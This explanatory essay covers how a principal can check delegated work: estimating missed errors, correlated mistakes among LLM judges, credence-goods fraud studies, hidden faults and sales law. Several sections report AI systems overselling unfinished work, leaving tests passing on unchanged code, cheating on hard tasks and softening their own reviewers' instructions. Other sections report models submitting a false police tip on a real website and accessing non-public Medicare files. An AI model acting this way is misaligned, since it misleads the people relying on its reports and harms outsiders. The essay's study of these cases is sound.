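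Checkers can also overlap too little. If one concentrates on amounts and the other on dates, they will share few findings even when they have found nearly everything, and the estimate will be too high. In software inspections, though, researchers have mostly found estimates that are too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that the underestimates are substantial and that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An owner with two checkers should therefore treat 8 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

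Independence is especially doubtful when both checkers are language models. A single LLM judge can overlook many false reports of success, so a company may want to add a second from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes. The questions were multiple-choice, with three wrong answers each. When both models in a pair drawn from 71 models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

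Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. An AI checker can approve another agent's mistake for the same reason.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and recorded when they were wrong. They converted n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

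n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.206, this gives about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

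Hossain and colleagues measured preferences between answers, so these figures don't show how many invoice errors two models would both miss. The models would probably still miss some of the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge, and these errors persisted when the language models were run at higher effort.

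Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A company may therefore need one group of judges to get the best verdict and another to estimate how much its checkers miss.

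The owner can check the invoices more directly by taking a random 60 of the 968 that neither checker flagged and comparing them with the bank statements herself, including the exchange rates. If 28 errors remain, her sample has about an 83% chance of containing at least one, compared with 39% if only 8 remain. Finding one error wouldn't settle how many remain, but if it is of a kind that neither checker ever reported, she has probably found the kind of error they both miss.

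## Work whose quality the principal cannot judge

Checking a sample only helps if the checker can recognise a gap. The owner can compare an invoice with a bank statement, but the agent also delivers judgements, and she has nothing to compare those with. Suppose the agent tells her that the books for the previous three years are unreliable too, and that rebuilding them will cost 900 dollars. She agrees. Afterwards the old books balance and her tax adviser has no complaints. An hour of tidying might have achieved the same, but she can't tell, and she still won't be able to after using the books for another year.

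The rebuilt books are a credence good because the principal cannot judge their quality, just as a driver who can see only that the car runs cannot judge the repair.

### Three kinds of fraud

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways in which an expert can cheat such a customer.

| Fraud | What the garage does | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one | The car still doesn't work properly |
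| Overtreatment | An expensive repair when a cheap one would have been enough | Only the judgement of someone who can tell whether the old part was faulty |
| Overcharging | A cheap repair, with a bill for an expensive one | A record of the work, or the absence of a replaced part |

The principal can therefore detect undertreatment from the end state and overcharging from a log. Overtreatment is the hardest to detect because the garage did everything on the bill and the car runs.

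A safeguard against one fraud can encourage another. Suppose the customer pays only if the car works but can't see what the garage did. A dishonest garage will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, since doing the expensive repair would cost it more and earn nothing extra. If the customer asks for the old parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do, but it may replace a sound part if the expensive repair is more profitable. Likewise, an owner who demands a full log of the rebuilt books could end up paying for 30 hours of real but unnecessary work.

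### Sending in a case with a known answer

To get around this problem, researchers have given experts cases in which the researchers already knew what work was needed. Planting errors (error seeding) tests whether a checker finds faults. A case with a known answer can also test whether an expert admits that little or nothing needs doing.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, did this with computer repairs. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes the set-up. The researchers bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one of the two memory chips in each, which produced a startup message that correctly indicated a memory problem. They took the computers to randomly selected repair shops in Austria, followed a script and asked for an itemised bill. Some shops learned that an insurance company would pay.

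Computer repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew the customer was insured, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. The bills showed that the shops had mainly supplied unnecessary parts and charged for too many hours. Every computer had the same fault, so differences in the repairs needed can't explain the higher price. But the 80% figure compares two groups of bills, so it doesn't measure the share of shops that cheated, and some of the cheaper bills may also have been inflated.

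Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 randomly selected dentists in Switzerland. He had slight tooth decay that had not gone past the enamel. Under the Swiss guidelines, a dentist should not drill or fill such a tooth, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. At every visit he showed the same X-ray, was examined, and asked for a recommendation and a cost estimate.

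Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended treatment the patient didn't need, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

That much disagreement suggests that some dentists made honest mistakes, since a dentist who only wanted the money would have no reason to pick a different tooth from his colleagues. Money probably played a part too. Dentists with free time recommended unnecessary treatment more often, and each additional day's wait for an appointment lowered the probability of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. This correlation could also arise if patients avoid bad dentists and so leave them with more free time. The researchers measured only recommendations, as the patient never had the fillings. They did not test undertreatment because that would have meant leaving a patient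 who needed treatment without it.

A passenger who secretly knows the shortest route and the correct fare can test taxi rides in the same way. Balafoutas and colleagues published such an experiment on Athens taxis in 2013. A driver can commit all three frauds, by taking a detour, manipulating the meter or failing to reach the destination.

### Comparing safeguards in the laboratory

These experiments measure fraud but provide less evidence about how to prevent it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter compared four safeguards in a laboratory experiment with 936 students, who played either sellers or customers for 16 rounds.

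In each round, a customer needed either a cheap or an expensive service, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Sellers posted a price for each. If a customer decided to buy, the seller learned which service the customer needed, then chose which one to provide and which price to charge. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. If the service was sufficient, the customer gained 10 points minus the price. If it wasn't, the customer gained nothing and still paid. Anyone who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

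The researchers then added two rules, separately and together. Under liability, sellers had to provide a service that solved the problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the service they had provided.

| Rule | Customers who bought | Undertreated, of those who needed the expensive service | Overcharged, of those who needed and got the cheap service | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved |
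|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

Hardly any seller posted the prices that were supposed to make verifiability work. Economic theory had predicted that either rule would be enough. Verifiability should work because sellers can win customers' trust by posting prices that earn the same profit on both services, such as 6 and 10 points. They then have no reason to prefer one service and might as well provide the right one. The most common prices were instead 6 and 8, which give a profit of 4 points on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, so the seller gains by undertreating. Even sellers who did post equal-profit prices often provided the expensive service unnecessarily.

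After this experiment, the researchers concluded that asking a mechanic for the replaced part can't solve the problem. That conclusion may be too strong, since the customers in the experiment learned only which service they had received. A driver who takes the old part to another mechanic can also find out whether it was faulty.

The other two safeguards were reputation, which let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition, which let them choose among four sellers. Without liability or verifiability, reputation increased the share of customers who bought, from 45% to 63%, and reduced overcharging, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. The researchers suggest that customers may have become too trusting. A customer who needs the cheap service can't be undertreated, so a bad seller can keep a good reputation for some time.

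Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and brought in more customers, but it didn't make sellers more honest overall. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013), a later experiment, found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. An owner who can't judge the work should therefore be wary of choosing the agent with the lowest quote or the most satisfied customers, since those customers may not have been able to judge it either.

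Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds. Customers still earned only 1.00 point on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. An owner who has no safeguards and doesn't know the agent may do better to leave a job undone if it isn't urgent.

### What the principal can do

The laboratory result favours liability, so the owner might refuse to pay for the rebuilt books unless the agent also covers any penalty caused by an error in them. However, customers in the experiment paid more under liability, an average of 7.77 points compared with 7.08 without it. When sellers faced both liability and competition, they earned less than they would have by staying out of the market, so a strict guarantee combined with hard bargaining may drive good agents away.

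Liability is also much harder to impose outside a laboratory. In the experiment, the software made undertreatment impossible. A real customer has to prove undertreatment, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer ask how a patient could prove to a court that he is still in pain. The result may also depend on what the customer did. If the owner gave the agent incomplete records, they will argue about whose fault the penalty was. An AI agent has no money, so the owner would need the promise from the company that supplies it.

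Liability can encourage overtreatment too. Sellers in the experiment always knew what the customer needed, but real experts are often unsure, so a doctor who can be sued for doing too little has a reason to order extra tests. Overtreatment was rare in the experiment, at 2% to 6% of cases without reputation or competition, but it seems to be a major problem in medicine, where insurers also pay much of the bill and doctors often can't set their own prices.

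Separating diagnosis from execution deals with overtreatment more directly. If one person decides what the books need and another does the work, the first gains nothing by recommending a rebuild. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for this reason. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment in Chinese hospitals in which doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the drug sales.

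The separation means that the owner pays a second fee and that both the adviser and the bookkeeper have to learn the case. If the main effort lies in finding out what is wrong, she may pay for most of the job twice. The separation also fails if the bookkeeper secretly pays the adviser for referrals. The bookkeeper can still do less than the adviser ordered, so the owner still needs the log.

A principal spends less on second opinions if she asks for them only when the first recommendation is expensive. The dentist experiment can be used to estimate roughly what a second opinion is worth. Suppose a patient believes that half of recommendations like his are unnecessary. A second dentist like those in the experiment would advise against an unnecessary treatment 72% of the time. By the cost rule for checks, the second opinion is worth up to 0.5 × 0.72 × 535, or about 190 francs. This estimate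 assumes the two dentists make their mistakes independently and that the second never rejects a treatment the patient needs.

A dentist giving a second opinion should know from the start that he won't get the work, because otherwise he has his own reason to recommend it. He should also see the X-ray before he hears the first dentist's conclusion. If the two disagree, the patient still doesn't know who is right but has a reason to wait or pay for a third opinion.

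Telling an expert about a second opinion may achieve little. At some visits, the test patient told the dentist that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and expected a diagnosis from there too, but this made no significant difference to the recommendations. In another Chinese experiment that Gottschalk and colleagues cite, patients with flu-like symptoms told the doctor they had read about the misuse of antibiotics, and prescriptions fell from 64% to 39%. Those patients knew a general rule that applied to their case, whereas the dental patient had signalled only that somebody else might look at his X-ray, and the dentists may not have taken an internet diagnosis seriously.

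The owner can also use the researchers' method to test the agent before she hires it. She could pay an accountant she trusts to examine one year's books, then ask the agent what work those books need. The test should include books that need a rebuild as well as books that need nothing, or an agent that always answers "nothing" will pass.

One case is a weak test. An agent that recommends unnecessary work 28% of the time has about a 19% chance (0.72^5) of passing five cases that need none. Running more cases takes up a human expert's time, so the method suits an insurer or a large company better than a single customer. It is cheaper with AI agents, since the owner can give the same books to many at once, but someone still has to establish the right answer. An agent may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. For the hardest work, there may be no accountant whose answer the owner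 could use as the standard.

### AI systems and work that is hard to check

Training may give an AI agent a reason to make its work look better than it is, even though the agent doesn't charge for the work. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In his experience, AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking".

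He suspects the cause is how developers grade the systems during training. If a grader can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good, both get the same reward, and work that only looks good usually takes less effort. On tasks that a program can check reliably, a system can't get the reward just by making its work look good.

Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling concurrent operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

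Another time, he had AI systems write questions that take several steps to answer, and some gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see examples, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem, but it immediately named the flaw when he asked whether there were any issues. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

These are one user's observations, and Anthropic has released newer models since. Greenblatt adds that he uses AI in unusual ways, often letting agents run for a long time on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that he can't always tell misbehaviour from incompetence. His hard-to-check tasks also tended to be difficult in other ways. To find out whether the difficulty of checking causes the overselling, somebody would have to compare equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easy they are to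 check. However, he could report only the cases he caught, and he presumably missed more of them on hard-to-check work.

In an online reply to the essay, an AI company employee who said he sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" did not dispute the observations but thought the essay left out some good news. He wrote that current systems don't strategically hide their mistakes and generally admit them when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed that they usually admit mistakes but was less sure that they never take steps to cover them up.

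For the owner, this matters more than whether the agent has bad motives, because she can ask a general question even if she doesn't understand the work. When a model had left a task unfinished, Greenblatt usually only had to ask whether it had completed the full instructions, and it immediately said it hadn't. But if an agent answers that the work is complete, the owner still has only the agent's report.

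Other commenters doubted that "misaligned" was the right word. One saw much of the behaviour as something between bad intentions and lack of ability, and another said that employees in large organisations also exaggerate their results to win promotion. A third mentioned that Anthropic claimed to have improved many of these behaviours in its next model, Opus 4.7. Several users reported the same problems in their own work. One quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who had used Claude to help write a paper. Because he knew the physics, Schwartz could see that Claude had adjusted parameters to make graphs match when it should have looked for the errors.

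Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future systems as his were for the models he used. He thought it would very likely persist where human experts often disagree and where checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

### AI systems as second opinions

Greenblatt also tried having a second AI review the first one's work. This usually gave a mostly accurate picture, but it had weaknesses that human reviewers can share. The AI reviewers sometimes accepted a persuasive write-up of work that hadn't achieved its goal. They often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. When the agent doing the work set up its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a milder review.

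Redwood Research estimates that, in the cases where the problems were worst, his tailored instructions and reviews resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. The tailoring took human judgement, and he expected a general-purpose solution to do less well. He also had the impression that reviewers were worse at judging a project when the agents had already been using reviews to guide their work. This may be because the agents had learned what satisfies a reviewer.

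The owner should therefore choose the reviewer herself, give it the original books, and hold back the agent's explanation until the reviewer has reached its own conclusion. She should name the faults that worry her most. If she can't, she can get a list from the accountant who prepared her test cases.

### Hard to check now, or for good

A reply to Greenblatt's essay pointed out that much of what is hard to check now will be easier to check later. Nobody can say today whether a business strategy is good, but if it contains predictions, many of them will have come true or failed in six months. The commenter contrasted this with questions such as whether a plan for AI safety research is good, on which experts may still disagree after two years.

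Later events can test only some of the advice the owner's agent may give her. If it tells her that a customer will never pay a $20,000 bill, the customer may prove it wrong by paying. If it tells her to rebuild the old books and she does, she can't find out later whether the advice was good, because she will never see how the original books would have served her.

The owner can still keep the evidence a better judge would need, such as a copy of the books from before the rebuild, just as a patient can keep the X-ray from before the dentist drilled. If she later meets an accountant she trusts, he can look at the old books and tell her whether an hour of tidying would have been enough. Where accountants disagree, the copy won't settle the question, and she has to decide whether to spend the 900 dollars without expecting to learn if she was right.

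When the advice includes a prediction, the principal should ask the agent to write down what it expects to happen and by when. "The tax office will reject these books" has no deadline, so if the office never writes, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong. "If you file with the old books, the office will send a query by the end of June" gives her a date to check.

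## Faults that appear later

The owner filed her tax return from the reconciled books two months ago, and since then no supplier has sent a reminder and the tax office hasn't written. This is some evidence that the books are right, but its strength depends on whether an error would have caused trouble by now and whether she would have heard about it.

### Why a fault stays hidden

Some faults have no effect until somebody uses the result. If the agent entered the wrong purchase price for a plot of land, the error may not matter until the owner sells the land ten years later and works out her profit.

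Other faults hurt somebody else. Suppose a customer paid the same bill twice and the agent recorded the second payment as a new sale. The customer has lost the money, while the owner's accounts look slightly better than they should. The owner will probably learn of the mistake only if the customer notices it and writes to her.

A fault may also appear only under rare conditions. In PhillyVoice, the law professor Anat Lior describes a research model at Anthropic that had to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real government website and submitted the form there. Nobody could have seen this fault in the model's work as long as the copy loaded.

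Lior calculates that if agents do a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day. An owner who gives an agent 50 tasks a year would wait 200 years, on average, to see it once. The developer is therefore in a much better position to find such a fault than any single customer. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which also brings out rare behaviour, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

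### What silence proves

Suppose the owner knows from earlier jobs that the finished books have a 20% chance of containing a fault, and that faults surface at a constant rate, half within the first 60 days, half of the remainder in the next 60 days, and so on.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 jobs like hers, the books contain a fault in 200. After 60 days, 100 of those faults have surfaced. Of the 900 jobs with no reported fault, 100 (11%) contain a hidden one. After 120 days, that falls to 50 of 850 jobs (6%).

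The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we know what followed. Let p be the chance of a fault at delivery and S(t) the share of faults still hidden after t days. Sound work always stays silent, and faulty work stays silent with probability S(t), so

chance of a fault after t silent days = p × S(t) ÷ (p × S(t) + 1 − p).

In the example, S(t) = 0.5^(t/60). At 60 days this is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11%.

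But some faults never surface, such as the bill paid twice to a supplier who keeps quiet. Suppose these make up 40% of the total, and the other 60% surface as before. Then

S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^(t/60).

At 60 days, S(t) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the chance of a fault is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or 15%. S(t) never falls below 0.4, however long the owner waits, so the chance of a fault never falls below 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 9%.

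| Days without a complaint | Chance of a fault if all faults surface eventually | Chance of a fault if 40% never surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 11% | 15% |
| 120 | 6% | 12% |
| 240 | 1.5% | 10% |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 9% |

The two columns describe owners who have had exactly the same experience. To learn which column applies to her, the owner would have to closely inspect some old jobs that never caused trouble.

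Inspection is also faster than waiting. Suppose she has somebody check the finished books, the check would find a fault 80% of the time if there were one, and it finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls from 20% to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or just under 5%, on the day of the check. Waiting would take about 139 days to produce the same drop if every fault surfaced eventually. If 40% of faults never surface, no amount of waiting would lower the chance that far, but the check still would if it finds those faults as easily as the others.

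Only the days when somebody is using the result count. If the books spend the first 60 days in a drawer, the chance of a fault is still 20% when she takes them out. The constant rate is also a simplification. A tax office may look at a return once, months after she files it. Until then, the lack of a complaint from the office is no evidence that the return is free of errors that only the office would notice.

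People who notice a fault may also not tell the owner, who can't distinguish an unreported fault from one that never surfaces. If people eventually notice every fault but only half of those who notice one report it, the chance that a fault exists is 16% after 60 days without a report, and it never falls below 11%.

### How sales law deals with late faults

When a fault appears after the principal has accepted the work, someone has to bear the loss. Sales law has detailed rules about who bears it for goods. These rules mostly don't govern services such as bookkeeping, but the owner can use them as models for her own terms.

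Lawyers distinguish obvious defects, such as a dent in a machine's casing, from latent defects that a reasonable inspection at delivery would not reveal, such as a crack inside a sealed bearing. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980), which covers many sales between businesses in different countries, builds on this distinction in three steps.

Article 38 requires the buyer to examine the goods, or have them examined, as soon as is practicable. Under Article 39, she loses the right to rely on a defect unless she tells the seller what is wrong within a reasonable time after she discovered it or ought to have discovered it. For an obvious defect, that time starts around when she should have finished examining the goods. For a latent defect, it starts when the defect becomes clear enough that she ought to notice it. Either way, her right ends two years after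 she actually received the goods, unless the seller's guarantee sets a different period. Article 40 denies these defences to a seller who knew of the facts behind the defect, or could not have been unaware of them, and didn't disclose them.

The duty to examine the goods and give notice makes the buyer look for faults while the evidence is fresh and the seller can still repair the goods or claim against his own supplier, but a buyer with a good claim can lose it by being slow. The two-year limit lets an honest seller stop worrying about old sales, but it leaves a careful buyer without a claim if his machine fails in the third year. Without Article 40, a seller who knew about a crack would gain by keeping quiet until the two years were over. With this exception, though, the two sides may have to argue about what the seller knew. A log helps here, because if it shows that a bookkeeper never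 opened invoices 701 to 1,000, he can hardly say he didn't know he had skipped them.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer can revoke her acceptance if a defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to her. She must have accepted them either because she reasonably expected the seller to fix the defect or because she hadn't discovered it. If she hadn't discovered it, the reason must be that it was hard to find or that the seller had reassured her. "All 1,000 reconciled" would be such an assurance. She also has to act within a reasonable time, and before the goods have changed substantially for reasons other than their own defects.

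This rule protects a buyer who trusted the seller's report. She can't return a machine over a scratch, because the loss of value must be substantial, or return one she has worn out, because of the condition about changes. A buyer whose goods have a smaller defect has to keep them, though she may still claim damages if she gives notice in time.

Limitation periods set the deadline for suing. For sales of goods, the US Uniform Commercial Code normally allows four years from delivery, whether or not the buyer knew of the defect. If a warranty explicitly covers future performance, the period can start when the defect is discovered. In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 gives people who claim that negligence caused hidden damage six years from the damage, or three years from when they knew or should have known the essential facts, whichever ends later. An outer limit of fifteen years from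 the negligent act normally applies, but it doesn't protect a defendant who deliberately concealed the facts.

A period that starts at delivery is easy to calculate, but it can run out before anyone could have found the fault. Starting the period at discovery avoids this injustice but leaves the agent exposed to claims for longer, and the court may have to decide, years later, when the principal should have noticed the fault. The fifteen-year limit is a compromise between the two.

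The owner could write similar terms into the bookkeeping contract. They might require the agent to correct for free any error she reports within two years of delivery, with no time limit for gaps the agent knew about and didn't mention. She would still have to show that a late problem came from a broken promise, and a bad result alone may not prove that.

Under several of these rules, the time limit starts when the buyer should have discovered the defect, even if she didn't. An owner who waits for complaints may therefore lose her claim as well as her chance to limit the damage.

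### A false tip in Philadelphia

Two incidents in 2026 show how long such discoveries can take. In both, an AI company was the principal because it had delegated a task to its own model, and the people affected were outsiders with no part in the task.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had the tip form. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Lior, the page described no suspect. She adds that the model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or buying something, but not submitting a form.

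The website's records contained the tip from the first day, but it was marked as spam, so it never reached an investigator. This prevented most of the harm but also removed the most likely source of a complaint. The model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so a detective who became suspicious would have had nobody to contact. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*.

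Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing its own test records. ITmedia reports that this review began in July with cybersecurity tests and that Anthropic later extended it to tests involving real websites. A search of cybersecurity tests alone wouldn't normally turn up a murder tip. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a wider search had also uncovered a fourth cybersecurity break-in, which dated from January, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three.

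The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October and that they met the company's representatives the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). PhillyVoice and ITmedia say Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, but they may be referring to the meeting.

The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable, while Anthropic wrote that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". Both may be right. If a false tip had sent detectives to somebody's door, it would have done more harm, and Anthropic would probably have heard about it in July.

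### Medicare files in Australia

The other incident involved the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model by giving it research questions to answer from published statistics. While working on a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, the model gained access to non-public files on the portal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

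Someone who read only the model's answer might have noticed nothing wrong, since a figure for spending on skin medicines looks the same whatever its source. The Australian systems didn't detect the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its earlier records for other organisations its models had affected, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the most detailed timeline, drawn from documents released by the Australian government. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training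 runs".

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company found out | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| The company told those affected | 7 or 8 October, 9 or 10 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |

Here too, the sources disagree slightly on dates. OpenAI dates its discovery to mid-August. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, implies early August. It also dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

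OpenAI could have told the government sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the incident didn't come up. Nine days later the company emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, check that mailbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

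The delay before discovery and the delay before notification have different causes. Until August, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done, and could have found out only by searching its records. After that, it was in much the same position as the seller in Article 40, who knows of a defect that the buyer can't see. Ghaffary reports that US officials have since said they require AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents.

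A company has reason to check its facts before alarming anyone, and ITmedia reports that Anthropic told the police after finishing its technical checks. But taking four weeks didn't guarantee that OpenAI's notice was accurate. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. An Australian briefing for ministers repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials in a public statement among the things the model had retrieved.

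A notice of a fault therefore needs checking like any other report, and Services Australia was right to go through its own logs to see whether the model had done more than the email described.

Both timelines describe faults that somebody eventually found. They can't show how long such faults usually stay hidden, because they leave out the ones nobody has found yet.

### Setting review dates

When the owner accepts the books, she can list the events that would expose different kinds of error and set a review date for each. Suppliers usually send reminders within a couple of months, so she might check unpaid bills after 90 days. She might check the tax figures once the tax office has assessed her return, and the purchase price of the land before she offers it for sale.

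She should set these dates at delivery, because later the lack of complaints will seem a good reason to skip the review. She should also write down what she will inspect on each date. Comparing 20 paid bills with the suppliers' own statements could turn up an error that nobody has mentioned, whereas a note to "see whether the books are still fine" will probably lead her to conclude that they are.

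If the chance of a fault is 20%, another check of the whole job would find 80% of faults, and finding one would save her 2,000 dollars, the check is worth up to 320 dollars at delivery. If a long time then passes without a fault appearing, and 40% of faults would still be hidden by then, the check is still worth up to 145 dollars. The saving may also have shrunk by then, for example because a supplier who was paid twice has gone out of business.

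### Keeping the logs

The owner can investigate a late fault only if she still has the log, the saved copy of the original books and the written terms. Suppose again that half of the faults that will eventually surface do so in the first 60 days, half of the rest in the next 60 days, and so on. If the accounting program deletes its log after 90 days, about 35% of these faults will surface after the log is gone, compared with about 1.5% if it keeps the log for a year.

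Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, so a company that deleted its test records after 60 days would not have found it that way. The January break-in was discovered more than six months later. The owner should keep her log at least until the deadline for making a claim, which may be several years away.

If she estimates the 60 days from her own past jobs, the estimate will probably be too short, because a fault that takes three years to appear can't yet be in her records of last year's work. She should give more weight to older jobs and add a margin.

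Storing logs for a long time is risky because they can contain customers' names and bank details, which a thief could steal or privacy law may require her to delete. She could keep the list of actions, dates and payment numbers for the full period and delete the contents of the documents sooner. She could still see which invoices the agent opened and what it changed, although she might not be able to tell why.

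### Hearing from the people affected

Customers and suppliers can report a fault only if they know whom to tell, so any message or form the agent sends should name the owner's company and give an address for complaints. The owner should make sure that somebody reads what arrives there every day and can tell a serious complaint from a routine query. She can also find out in advance whom she would have to notify if the agent harmed somebody, so that an urgent warning doesn't end up in a general mailbox.

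But a complaints address only helps with faults that somebody notices and wants to report. A supplier who was paid twice may not notice, or may not want to say so. The owner can instead send each supplier a short letter asking what her company owes or has overpaid, as auditors often do. A supplier who would not have volunteered this may still answer a direct question truthfully, and a false answer would at least be in writing.

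When she finds a fault, she should look for others like it. If the agent used the wrong exchange rate on one invoice, she can search the log for every other invoice in euros. She should then widen the search to other kinds of work, including jobs that gave her no reason to worry.

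## Inferring from a bad result whether the promise was broken

Five months after the owner files her return, the tax office fines her $600 for understating her income. The agent may have skipped part of the work it promised. It may also have done everything it promised and been unlucky, or kept a promise that didn't suit her purpose.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
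| The agent broke its promise | It marked a customer's invoice as reconciled without comparing it with the bank statement | A log with no such comparison |
| The agent kept its promise and was unlucky | The bank's statement left out a payment, so the agent compared it properly and marked the invoice as unpaid | A corrected statement from the bank |
| The promise was the wrong one | A customer paid for work that nobody had invoiced. The terms required an invoice for every payment out of the account, but not for every payment in | The written terms, which the agent could meet in full without noticing the payment |

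If the owner can trace the missing income to one invoice and the log shows that the agent never opened it, she knows the agent broke its promise. Often the log is gone, or it shows only that the agent opened the invoice, which fits both careful and careless work. She then has to judge how strongly the fine itself suggests a broken promise.

The wrong total proves that the agent broke its promise if it promised a correct one, but is only indirect evidence if it promised just to make the comparisons. She also has to consider what the agent had to work with. Li and Hsee argue in *Blaming the Strawless Brickmaker* that a chief executive who judges a personnel department by the people it hired should also consider the constraints it faced.

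### How much one failure proves

Suppose 20% of agents are careless and fail on 30% of jobs. The rest are careful but still fail on 10%, because good work sometimes turns out badly.

Out of 1,000 jobs, careless agents do 200 and fail on 60, while careful agents do 800 and fail on 80. Careless agents account for 60 of the 140 failures, so one failure raises the chance that the owner's agent is careless from 20% to 43%. They also account for 140 of the 860 successes, so one success lowers that chance only from 20% to 16%.

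If she accuses every agent that fails once of carelessness, she will be wrong more often than right. One failure may still be enough reason to replace the agent, since a new one has only a 20% chance of being careless.

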